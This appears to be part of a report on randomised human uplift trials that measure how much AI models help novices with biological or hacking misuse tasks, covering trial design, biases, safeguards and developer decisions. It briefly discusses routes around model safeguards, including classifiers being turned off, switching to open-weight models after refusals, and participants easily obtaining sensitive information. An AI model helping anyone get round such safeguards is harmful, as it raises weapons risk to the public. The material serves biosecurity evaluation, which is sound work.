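Between weeks two and eight, people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The AI arm's votes were split among three companies' models, so this doesn't show that YouTube was more helpful than AI as a whole. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text.

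However, participants can misjudge whether AI is helping them. The AI arm succeeded at cell culture sooner than the control arm, so the models were probably helping somewhat even as their users lost faith in them. The developers in METR's first trial made the opposite mistake and thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Evaluators should be wary of using satisfaction surveys to measure uplift or to decide who is good with AI.

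The cloning task shows the clearest sign of a skill problem. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the control arm did, but they were no better at requesting the correct ones. The models quickly gave them something to act on, and they knew too little to see when it was wrong. More practice with chatbots might have taught them to check, but a better model would have made checking less necessary.

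### When a model does better alone

For work at a computer, evaluators can give the model the same questions without a user to estimate how much of its ability users fail to draw on. Zhang and colleagues did this in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
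| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best model |

On the molecular biology test, novices who thought about a strong model's answers scored about half as high as they would have by copying them. The novices had several leading models and plenty of time, but they were poor at elicitation, which is evaluators' term for getting a model's best performance through means such as prompting, tools and practice.

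The study gives some idea of why. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Checking is usually sensible, but a novice who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they averaged only about 45%.

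The gap between models and their users is an imprecise measure of lost ability. The best model's score is high partly because that model was picked after the results were known, and a novice doesn't know in advance which model will do best. The gap can also go the other way, since the result on Humanity's Last Exam shows that a person and a model together can beat the model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the back-and-forth between them, but the participants could also search the web, so some of the human contribution may have been good searching. A few participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

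Evaluators should interpret a low score from novices with AI by comparing it with the model's score when it works alone. If the model also scores low, its ability is the limit, and better users might not help much. If the model scores well alone, its users are the limit, and the uplift could grow without a new model as people learn when to trust it. The comparison is less useful in a laboratory because the model can't do the physical work.

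One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues says trials tend to merge two questions. The first is how well people can use AI for a task now. The second, which is usually the one that matters for safety, is how well they could use it if the model were released and they had a few years to get better at using it. A trial with ordinary volunteers and a short introduction addresses the first question.

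### How agents change the skill that matters

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas a chatbot only gives advice. If an agent does most of the work, the user's own expertise should matter less and their skill at directing the agent should matter more.

Suppose a job has ten steps, and an expert passes each step 90% of the time and a novice 60%. Without AI, the expert finishes the job 35% of the time and the novice 0.6%. Now suppose an AI agent takes over eight steps. It passes each one 95% of the time if the user gives it clear goals and checks its progress, but 80% if the user directs it badly.

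| Chance of finishing, invented example | Directs the agent well | Directs the agent badly |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 54% | 14% |
| Novice | 24% | 6% |

Expertise makes almost a sixtyfold difference to the success rate without the agent, but only a little more than a twofold difference with it. Directing the agent well makes a fourfold difference. A well-directed agent adds about 19 percentage points to the expert's success rate and 23 to the novice's, so expertise only weakly moderates the difference in success rates. It still strongly affects the risk ratio, because the novice's success rate without the agent is close to zero. An expert who directs the agent badly is less likely to succeed than one working without it.

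The example treats expertise and skill at directing agents as separate, but they overlap. An expert knows which goals to set and is more likely to notice when an agent has gone wrong. Skill at directing agents could also matter less if better agents ask for missing information and check their own work. Users also have fewer serious errors to catch if newer models make fewer of them, as the re-examined Boston transcripts suggest.

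Misuse trials provide little direct evidence about any of this. The weak link between skill and risk among Anthropic's 832 banned accounts is consistent with expertise becoming less important, but it has other explanations, including poor measurement of skill. The shift should also be uneven, because software agents can already carry out many steps of a network attack, whereas someone still has to do the physical work in an ordinary biology laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models combined with easier interfaces or tools that automate laboratory work.

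Recruiting for hacking trials on security training alone is risky, because security professionals who have never managed an AI agent could show less uplift than office workers who use one every day.

### What trial designers can change

AI skill is the easiest of these traits to address. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers already measure it and filter applicants by it, balance it between the arms, provide introductory training, or adjust for it afterwards. Filtering is the most direct way to study capable users, but it needs a better test than a questionnaire. Recruiters could ask each applicant to solve an unfamiliar problem with a chatbot and see who gets the correct answer. However, people who pass are often the least willing to spend weeks in a control arm.

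Longer training avoids that problem, and Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training for future trials. A trial could compare a group without AI, a group with AI and a short introduction, and a group with AI and several weeks of practice on unrelated tasks. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much uplift increases with skill at using AI, which is close to the question about the next few years. However, adding a third group would leave fewer people in each, and the Boston trial was already too small for its main comparison. Trainers would also have to avoid teaching biology by accident. For example, showing participants which features of a cell culture to photograph would help them with the task itself as well as with using the chatbot.

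Participants need less skill with AI if they are given prepared tools. Researchers could build an agent with good instructions, access to scientific databases and a camera over the bench, then give it to every participant in the AI arm. The trial would then come closer to showing what the model makes possible, and it would represent attackers who get a ready-made tool from a more skilled accomplice. It would overstate the current uplift for someone working alone with an ordinary chatbot, so researchers would have to state which of these attackers the result applies to.

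Performance bonuses are the obvious remedy for weak motivation, and they would cost little because few participants succeed. If the Boston trial had paid $10,000 to each of the nine participants who finished the core tasks, the bonuses would have totaled $90,000, less than 5% of the trial's $1.9 million cost. But such a bonus is a weak incentive when success is rare. For a participant with a 6% chance of earning it, it is worth $600 on average, or less than $4 for each hour of the trial. Smaller payments for each completed step would probably keep more people trying. Either scheme would need strict controls on cheating, as in the Boston trial.

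Ethics boards limit how closely trials can reproduce the motives and pressures of real misusers. The boards at Harvard and MIT let Schechter and colleagues deceive participants only in ways that made them feel less secure than they were. The researchers could therefore simulate an attack on a real bank account while keeping the connection safe. Misuse trials can similarly use a harmless virus or an isolated practice network. But no board is likely to let researchers encourage participants to want to hurt people, or recruit and train volunteers who already do. Participants must also be free to leave, so trials cannot imitate the pressure that a violent group puts on its members.

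Researchers can still recruit people who are strongly committed to a lawful pursuit, such as competitive hackers or amateur biologists who spend weekends in community laboratories. Comparing them with paid students would test persistence imperfectly, because people who have spent years on a hobby are usually no longer novices at it.

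## Tasks and conditions that differ from real misuse

Even a trial of competitive hackers or weekend biologists would produce a misleading result if the task or setting were too unlike real misuse. No misuse trial can be fully realistic, so it helps to know whether each difference raises or lowers the result. The same difference can affect success rates and uplift in different directions. An easier task, for example, lets more people finish in both arms, but the gap between the arms may grow, shrink or stay the same.

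### Harmless tasks and missing stages

Participants in the Boston laboratory trial made an adeno-associated virus, which cannot replicate by itself and is simpler to build than influenza, according to Active Site. Their success rate was therefore probably higher than it would have been with a dangerous virus. The uplift in percentage points was probably higher too, because AI cannot add much to the success rate on a task that few people complete even with its help. If only one novice in a thousand could finish the real task with AI, the uplift would be at most 0.1 percentage points.

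Hong and colleagues also split the work into separate tasks, partly for safety. They supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants who had failed at cloning could still attempt virus production. In a real project, failure at one stage can prevent all the later stages.

The trial left out two early stages: acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. In an invented example, 10% of people finish the laboratory work without AI and 20% with it, but only 30% would have been able to get a working laboratory.

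| Invented example | Whole project without AI | Whole project with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial covers laboratory work only | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| AI doesn't help people get a laboratory | 3% | 6% | 3 points | 2 |
| AI doubles the chance of getting one, to 60% | 3% | 12% | 9 points | 4 |

Leaving out the early stages always inflates the success rate here. If AI is no use for those stages, the omission also greatly inflates the difference between the groups with and without AI. If AI is very useful for them, the omission inflates that difference only slightly, but the trial understates the risk ratio by half.

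Trials that ask for written plans or answers leave out the physical work. This probably raises both success and uplift, because language models are best at writing and participants can't make mistakes at the bench. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several of the mid-2025 models used in the Boston trial and measured a large uplift on problems at a computer, whereas the Boston trial found no significant effect on its core tasks. The participants and scoring also differed, so the type of task may not explain the whole gap. Safeguards can't explain the gap, because they were on in Zhang and colleagues' study, which found the larger uplift.

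Researchers can also test only one or a few of the many routes to an attack. Suppose people succeed by route A 10% of the time without AI and 12% with it, and by route B 2% of the time without AI and 20% with it. A trial of route A would show an uplift of 2 percentage points, and a trial of route B would show 18. Attackers who always took the better route would use A without AI and B with it, so their success rate would rise from 10% to 20%, an uplift of 10 points. The trial of route A would therefore understate their uplift, and the trial of route B would overstate it.

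The same problem affects hacking trials. A researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues worried that practice networks might not resemble the real ones attackers face, in which case "who cares about the uplift that's given?" That is a little too harsh, because an unrealistic task can still show whether a model helps with one skill, even though it can't show how many more attacks would succeed.

Forecasters discount trial results heavily because of this gap. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Boston trial would mean, respondents associated it with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their figure is a judgement, and the same respondents had overestimated how many people would finish the Boston tasks with AI.

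### Equipment, colleagues and time

The Boston participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and a sequencing service checked the DNA from their experiments within a day. Both must have made success more likely than it would be for someone working in a garage. But the researchers gave no laboratory training beyond safety, described each task only by its goal, and listed useless materials alongside the useful ones. Active Site says it deliberately made the conditions very challenging to see whether AI would help novices cope.

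Giving participants information can reduce uplift even though it makes a task easier. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this explains the one task on which they found no uplift. Every participant received the key paper, so nobody had to search the literature for it, which a model could have helped with. Providing a stocked laboratory might hide uplift in the same way if models are good at working out what to buy.

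The ban on messages and forum posts probably lowered success in both arms and raised the measured uplift, because novices who got stuck could ask only a chatbot for help. The restriction is fairly realistic for a lone attacker in hiding, but not for a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

A trial's time limit lowers success rates, but it can raise or lower the measured uplift, depending on how hard the task is. There is some evidence for both effects. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best answers at intervals and found that scores with AI kept rising on most tests while scores without it barely moved, so shorter sessions would have shown less uplift. In the Boston trial, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the control arm, so the control arm might have caught up a little more in a longer trial.

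The timetable also affected individual tasks. The Boston researchers released the RNA measurement task only in session 23 of 39, which left participants 17 sessions to finish it alongside their other tasks. This late start partly explains the low success rates on that task in both arms.

The trial also gave its AI arm uninterrupted access to the models, which an attacker might not have. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of help from AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. An attacker whose account the developer bans halfway through a project could therefore end up worse off than one who had relied on textbooks from the start. Ten-minute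 exercises are weak evidence about longer projects, but they give a reason not to assume that early help always has a lasting benefit.

### What the control arm can use

Measured uplift is smaller when the control arm has better resources, and Paskov and colleagues found that researchers choose very different control conditions. Some allow only a basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so even a control arm "without AI" uses earlier technology that people no longer call AI.

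"Internet only" is no longer a good description of how people without a chatbot look things up, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries with a firewall, and Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. Neither method can remove web pages written with a chatbot. The more carefully researchers keep AI out of the control arm, the less it resembles real internet use, and the more the measured uplift will overstate the advantage over an ordinary search today.

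An AI-free control arm is still the right choice for estimating how much AI as a whole has added. It also gives a fixed reference point for comparing trials from different years. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much that model adds to the ones people already have. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 18% with models that are already free to download and 20% with the new model, the new model's uplift is 10 points over the internet alone but 2 points over the existing models.

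The second standard also has a serious weakness: it can miss gains that build up over several releases. If each new model adds 2 points to the one before, five releases add 10 points, but a trial comparing any of these models with its predecessor would show only 2. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that shifting reference points create a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three arms, one without AI, one with existing models and one with the new model, would show both the total gain and the new model's contribution, but it would need more participants.

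### Safeguards on or off

The Boston trial used models without safety classifiers, which probably made both the AI arm's success and the uplift higher than they would have been with an ordinary public chatbot. This was a sensible choice for measuring what the models could do, and it represents an attacker who has bypassed the classifiers or has a model without them.

Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on and report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information. This may overstate how easily they got it, because the figure counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, including anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. The figure also reflects the safeguards of 2025. In a 2026 RAND study of seven models, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues found that the leading closed models, which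 people can use only through the developer's service, frequently refused or had their answers blocked when a question involved some risk.

A trial that offers participants only one model with safeguards may understate the help available to a real misuser, who can turn to another model if the first refuses. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking several models how a method of preparing patient samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered in full, in one case for five cents. A molecular biologist graded the best of their answers above the one from Claude Opus 5. This is a single example, with one harmless question and one grader.

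In a trial that uses public models, "safeguards on" isn't a stable condition. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of public models with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. The share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37% to 57% within a week, while it still refused almost all the hazardous ones. Between two earlier runs, the share of hazardous prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74%. The safeguards could easily change during an eight-week trial, and the researchers might not know.

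The model being tested can also change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was still designing a hacking study when the chosen model began refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

Hong and colleagues added new models during the trial as companies released them. The AI arm had GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in that arm got each new model on the same day, so the comparison with the control arm was still fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models rather than a single one.

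The table gives the probable direction of each difference. "Higher" means the trial probably shows a higher figure than the real situation in the second column would.

| Condition in the trial | Real situation | Measured success | Measured uplift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, simpler virus | Dangerous virus | Higher | Probably higher |
| Written plan (other trials) | Physical work | Higher | Higher |
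| Separate tasks | One continuous project | Higher | Probably higher |
| Stocked laboratory, nothing to acquire | Attacker must find and buy everything | Higher | Higher, unless AI is very useful for those stages |
| One route | Free choice of route | Lower | Either |
| Eight weeks | A year or more | Lower | Either; lower for very hard tasks |
| No messages or forum posts | Attacker with helpers | Lower | Probably higher |
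| No AI in the control arm | Ordinary search with AI summaries | Lower in the control arm | Higher |
| Safety classifiers off | Public chatbot with filters | Higher in the AI arm | Higher |
| Mid-2025 models | Current models | Lower in the AI arm | Lower |

Most of these entries come from reasoning about the conditions, since no misuse trial seems to have varied them one at a time. Counting the rows wouldn't show the overall direction of the bias, because one large difference could outweigh all the others. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the Boston trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI in the real world.

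### A second look at the cloning task

The row for mid-2025 models has the most direct evidence. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of what the 77 people in Boston's AI arm did during the cloning task. The team read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

To begin cloning, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17, and a suitable method for joining them. This choice needed no laboratory skill, and a model with enough information should have been able to make it for them.

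In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested any materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 people succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Counting them as correct made it look as if nearly everyone had failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues redid the count based on what each person used in their last attempt.

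| Stage of the cloning task | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) seemed to have succeeded at the hands-on work, but the rate could be as high as 41% on the new count. More than half of those who requested materials never had a workable approach, and the models often gave incorrect advice in the conversations.

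If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable approach may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench anyway.

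The headline result might still have been much the same. Four of the 12 people who succeeded at cloning also finished the other two core tasks. If a third of 25 had done so, the AI arm would have had about eight successes, compared with five in the control arm, a difference too small to detect reliably in a trial of that size.

The cause of a null result affects how far it applies to later models. If participants failed because they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot would probably not change the result, but it might if they failed because of wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the older models' consequential mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. The Boston trial remains good evidence of what mid-2025 models did for those novices, but it is weak evidence that current models would do as little.

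### Is hands-on know-how a lasting barrier?

The reanalysis is relevant to an older dispute about tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that are hard to put into words and usually learned by practice. If making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, even perfect instructions from a chatbot may not be enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* makes the best-known case for this barrier. It attributes the failures of past weapons programmes partly to expertise that stayed within particular teams and did not transfer through documents. Aum Shinrikyo's failures fit this account well.

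Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with a supervisor or weeks without one, that learning to run a whole procedure or recognise a common fault takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection than people assume.

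Part of their evidence is the number of people who acquire these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. Most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, though, so the numbers show that the skills can be taught but don't show that someone could learn them alone and in secret.

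The Boston trial is a better test because its participants had no instructor. Its results support both sides. More than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, a task that people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues call this rate much higher than anticipated, although it was close to what they had assumed when planning the trial. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach to cloning still failed, and few people in either arm produced the virus, even though the researchers supplied the DNA.

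So wrong advice explains part of what had looked like a lack of hands-on skill, but not all of it. Eight weeks is too short to show how long the remaining barrier lasts. Most novices would fail within 156 hours whether basic competence takes weeks to months, as Jia and colleagues believe, or the barrier is permanent for people without a mentor, but in the first case many would succeed later.

It would help if a future trial let some participants continue for several more months and gave a third group a correct written approach to a harmless task at the start, without a chatbot. If that group did no better than the control arm, hands-on skill would be the main obstacle, and if it did far better, the quality of advice would matter more. The two recent pieces that argue against a strong barrier share an author and both involve SecureBio, so they are not independent assessments.

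### How quickly results age

Laboratory trials take so long that their results are already old when published. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning no more than a fifth of the original effect remained, and 34% as weakened. Only 6% had become stronger. Most of the changes came within 15 months of publication.

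Those findings were about how models behave, not how well people perform with them, so the percentages don't carry over directly to uplift trials. But most of the expired findings described mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. A null result in an uplift trial could expire for the same reason if it depended on the models' mistakes. A finding of large uplift should stay valid for longer, unless developers strengthen the safeguards or the control arm gets better tools.

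Agents are also taking over steps that the Boston participants had to do themselves. Lee and colleagues tested agents that choose and operate specialised biological software. Many models scored around 80% on picking a suitable program for a given function, but they ran programs less reliably, often because they mishandled data. METR notes that outside developers may need months to build useful tools around a new model, so even a trial that starts on release day could miss help that becomes available later in the year.

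METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check the quicker automated tests that developers can repeat for every model. Most of the cost is fixed, so researchers can add another model fairly cheaply once they have recruited participants. Between trials, they could ask new models the questions from old conversations and see whether the answers have improved. This is far cheaper than another summer of laboratory work, but it can't show what a participant would have asked or done after getting a better answer.

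The control arm's results should last longer, because new models don't change what its 76 participants managed with the internet alone. METR says that before the Boston trial, experts disagreed widely about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI. The trial gave them a measured baseline.

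## What developers and regulators can conclude from these trials

Developers have to decide how strongly to guard a model before anyone knows how well volunteers represent attackers. A trial's effect on that decision depends partly on its result and partly on what the developer's rules require when the evidence is uncertain.

### How a trial counted in the case of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it "could not rule out the need" for them, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).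 It kept testing the model and said it might later turn the safeguards off.

Part of the evidence was a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, they had up to two days, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quotes Anthropic's judgement that the result was "sufficiently close" to prevent it from ruling out the danger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies, gives a ratio of 1.70 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary safeguards.

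Groups of eight to ten people can't reliably tell those two ratios apart. Suppose nine people in a control group average 20 points with a standard deviation of 12, and nine people using a model average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The ratio is 2.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 4. Treating the two models differently would have been hard to defend based on the trial alone, but Anthropic had other evidence. Opus 4 also did better on virus acquisition tasks and at using tools, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

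Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on know-how, access to materials and persistence. It didn't have to show that its contractors resembled terrorists, because its rule required it to show that the model was safe. Under a different rule, the same result could have led to a different decision.

| Result among volunteers | Rule: act once someone shows uplift | Rule: act unless someone rules uplift out |
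|---|---|---|
| Clearly large uplift | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| Uncertain | Release without them | Add safeguards |
| Clearly little uplift | Release without them | Release without them, if the volunteers are good enough proxies |

The Boston laboratory trial could not rule out that a model doubles people's chances of success, because its interval for the risk ratio reached 2.62. A developer that waits for proof of uplift would have released its model on this result, while one that acts on doubt would have kept its safeguards. Safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers block some legitimate questions and use extra computing power.

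In an earlier pilot in 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. AI can't add much to a success rate that is already high, so the result is weak evidence about uplift. If anything, the high success rate was slightly worrying, because it suggested that inexperience is less of a barrier than many people had assumed. Anthropic drew that inference cautiously, given the simple tasks and tiny sample, and later co-sponsored a larger study.

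### What the 2026 system cards use

Human trials were rare among developers in 2025. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies that July, it listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six. (OpenAI's study of biologists and students was by then 18 months old.)

Since then, Anthropic has largely stopped asking whether its best models could help novices. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons, so another positive trial with undergraduates would not change that classification. It is still unclear whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run more human evaluations on this question, develop new tests with outside groups,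 and commission independent risk assessments.

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports two human trials alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests. *Section 2*, part of an online digest of the card, gives figures for the trial on virology protocols. Participants' work contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people using an agentic version of Mythos Preview. The trial therefore measured uplift over both the internet and an existing model, which helps a developer decide whether to release another model.

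In the other trial, biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic scenario, and none produced a fully viable plan. *CB Threat Models*, from the same digest, reports that Anthropic judged the model below its threshold for new weapons. The company also relied on experts' observations that the model over-engineered its designs and was poor at separating feasible plans from infeasible ones. These are faults in the model, so they should affect other users too. But a strong team could discard the bad ideas itself, so the faults are better evidence that the model can't replace experts than that it can't speed them up.

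OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 relies on other methods, at least in the parts described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). One test asks the model to predict the results of unpublished experiments. In another, the model carries out several weeks of simulated laboratory work by itself. This approach avoids the problem of unskilled users, but it doesn't measure what a person could do with the model in a real laboratory. OpenAI also says it has no "indicative threshold" yet for concerning uplift in the simulation, so no score on that test would trigger safeguards automatically.

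OpenAI also had two leading experts in pandemic science try to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, and concluded that the model was weak at inventing new threats. Experts are an odd proxy for such an attacker because they can recognise a dangerous idea that a novice would overlook, though this makes their failure to find one more reassuring. But they deliberately held back knowledge that might have got more out of the model, so the exercise is weak evidence of what a hostile expert could do with it.

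### What each kind of result supports

If participants randomly assigned to use a model succeed clearly more often than those assigned to work without it, the model must have helped at least some of them. This refutes the claim that the model can't help anyone with the task. It doesn't show how many misusers would succeed, which also depends on how many people try, how closely they resemble the participants, and whether they can complete the parts of an attack that the trial left out.

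The size of the uplift also does not show who would become most dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that state-backed groups may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands. Insiders are a separate case because they can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

A null result is harder to use. The model may have helped some participants and misled others, or it may help people who were not in the trial. A trial with low statistical power may also have missed a real effect on its own participants. Such a trial can still be useful. Romero-Severson and colleagues watched people work with the model in their small pilot and identified points where controls might limit misuse without blocking useful work.

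To see how much a result should change an evaluator's mind, suppose she starts with a 30% belief that a model gives misusers substantial uplift. If the model doesn't help the volunteers, the trial still has a 2.5% chance of a false positive. With 36% power and volunteers who are perfect stand-ins, her belief after a null result should be:

(0.30 × 0.64) ÷ (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.975) ≈ 22%

| Invented trial | Belief after a positive result | Belief after a null result |
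|---|---|---|
| 36% power, perfect stand-ins | 86% | 22% |
| 90% power, perfect stand-ins | 94% | 4% |
| 90% power, but volunteers gain in only 60% of the cases where misusers would | 90% | 17% |
| The same, and volunteers also gain in 20% of the cases where misusers would not | 54% | 19% |

If the volunteers represent misusers perfectly, raising a trial's statistical power from 36% to 90% makes a null result far more reassuring. Most of that improvement disappears if the volunteers would not benefit in four out of ten cases where misusers would.

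The table also shows that a positive result isn't always the stronger kind of evidence. It is strong only if volunteers rarely gain from a model that wouldn't help misusers. Volunteers might well gain from such a model if the task is to write a plan and misusers would fail at the lab work, or if the trial removed safeguards that most misusers can't get past. In that case a positive result should raise her belief only to 54%.

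### "If these people could not, misusers cannot"

When bright, well-equipped volunteers fail at a task even with AI, people sometimes conclude that a less well-equipped terrorist couldn't do it either. This argument can be sound. It assumes that more ability, motivation, time, equipment or help never lowers a person's chance of success. If the participants match or exceed the attacker in all of these, and their task is no harder than the real one, the attacker's chance of success with AI can't be higher than theirs. Since uplift can't exceed the success rate with AI, the attacker's uplift can't be higher than the participants' success rate either.

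The argument fails if an attacker has even one important advantage over the participants, because that advantage could outweigh all of theirs. The Boston participants were ahead of potential attackers in some respects but behind in several.

| What matters | Boston participants compared with possible attackers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | Probably ahead of most |
| Equipment and materials | Ahead of someone working at home |
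| Difficulty of the task | Easier than the real one |
| Laboratory experience | Behind a technician or biologist |
| Time | Behind anyone with more than 156 hours |
| Skill with AI | Behind someone with months of practice |
| AI model | Behind anyone using a 2026 model |
| Helpers | Behind any organised group |

The trial therefore gives an upper bound on success only for a rather weak attacker, who works alone with a mid-2025 model and has no laboratory training, little time and little practice with AI. Even for this attacker, four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 13%.

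If experts gained nothing from a model, that doesn't show that novices would gain nothing either. Suppose AI raises experts' success on a task from 90% to 91% and novices' from 5% to 40%. The experts show almost no uplift because they hardly needed the help. Experts' success rate with the model sets an upper limit on novices' success rate, so a trial of experts is reassuring about novices only if the experts fail even with the model.

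To put an upper bound on attackers' chance of success, researchers could recruit people more capable than those attackers, such as experienced biologists, and give them months of time, a full laboratory, prepared AI tools and a model without safeguards. If all 60 participants failed at an easier, harmless version of the task, the upper bound on their success rate would be about 5%, and it would also apply to any weaker attacker. The trial would be expensive, though, and if the biologists succeeded, researchers would learn little about novices.

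The planning trial for Mythos Preview partly fits this pattern. Its participants had doctorates, so their failure is some evidence that less qualified people would fail too. But Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a well-funded team. The participants probably had no more money, time or range of skills than such a team, so their failure alone couldn't have ruled out that the model meets the threshold.

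### Whether a null result can reassure anyone

Someone can always name a kind of attacker whom the volunteers didn't represent. If that is enough to dismiss any null result, a trial can only increase concern about a model. Developers would then have little reason to pay for a trial, and regulators could never use one to justify lifting a restriction.

METR reports that the null result in Boston led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It is hard to decide how much reassurance a null result justifies, and easier to decide fairly before the result is known.

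Suppose evaluators agree in advance that an uplift of 15 percentage points among misusers would call for stronger safeguards, and that misusers' uplift could exceed the volunteers' by at most 5 points. A trial is then reassuring if the upper limit of its confidence interval is below 10 points. The Boston trial, with an upper limit of 6, would have passed. If the evaluators had set the trigger at 10 points instead, the upper limit would have had to be below 5, and the trial would have failed. Evaluators who set the trigger after seeing the data could therefore have chosen whether the trial passed.

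Developers and regulators must also settle whether the trigger is a difference in percentage points or a ratio. A trigger of 15 percentage points is lenient, because an increase that large would have more than tripled the success rate of the Boston control arm. The trial would have failed under a rule triggered by a doubling of that rate, however small the allowance for misusers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests equivalence testing for trials meant to show a small effect or none. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is below a set limit, whereas an ordinary test checks only whether it differs from zero. Showing that an effect is below a low limit takes a large sample. If one person in ten succeeds in each arm, a trial needs about 140 people per arm for an 80% chance of getting the upper limit on the effect below 10 percentage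 points, and about 570 per arm to get it below 5.

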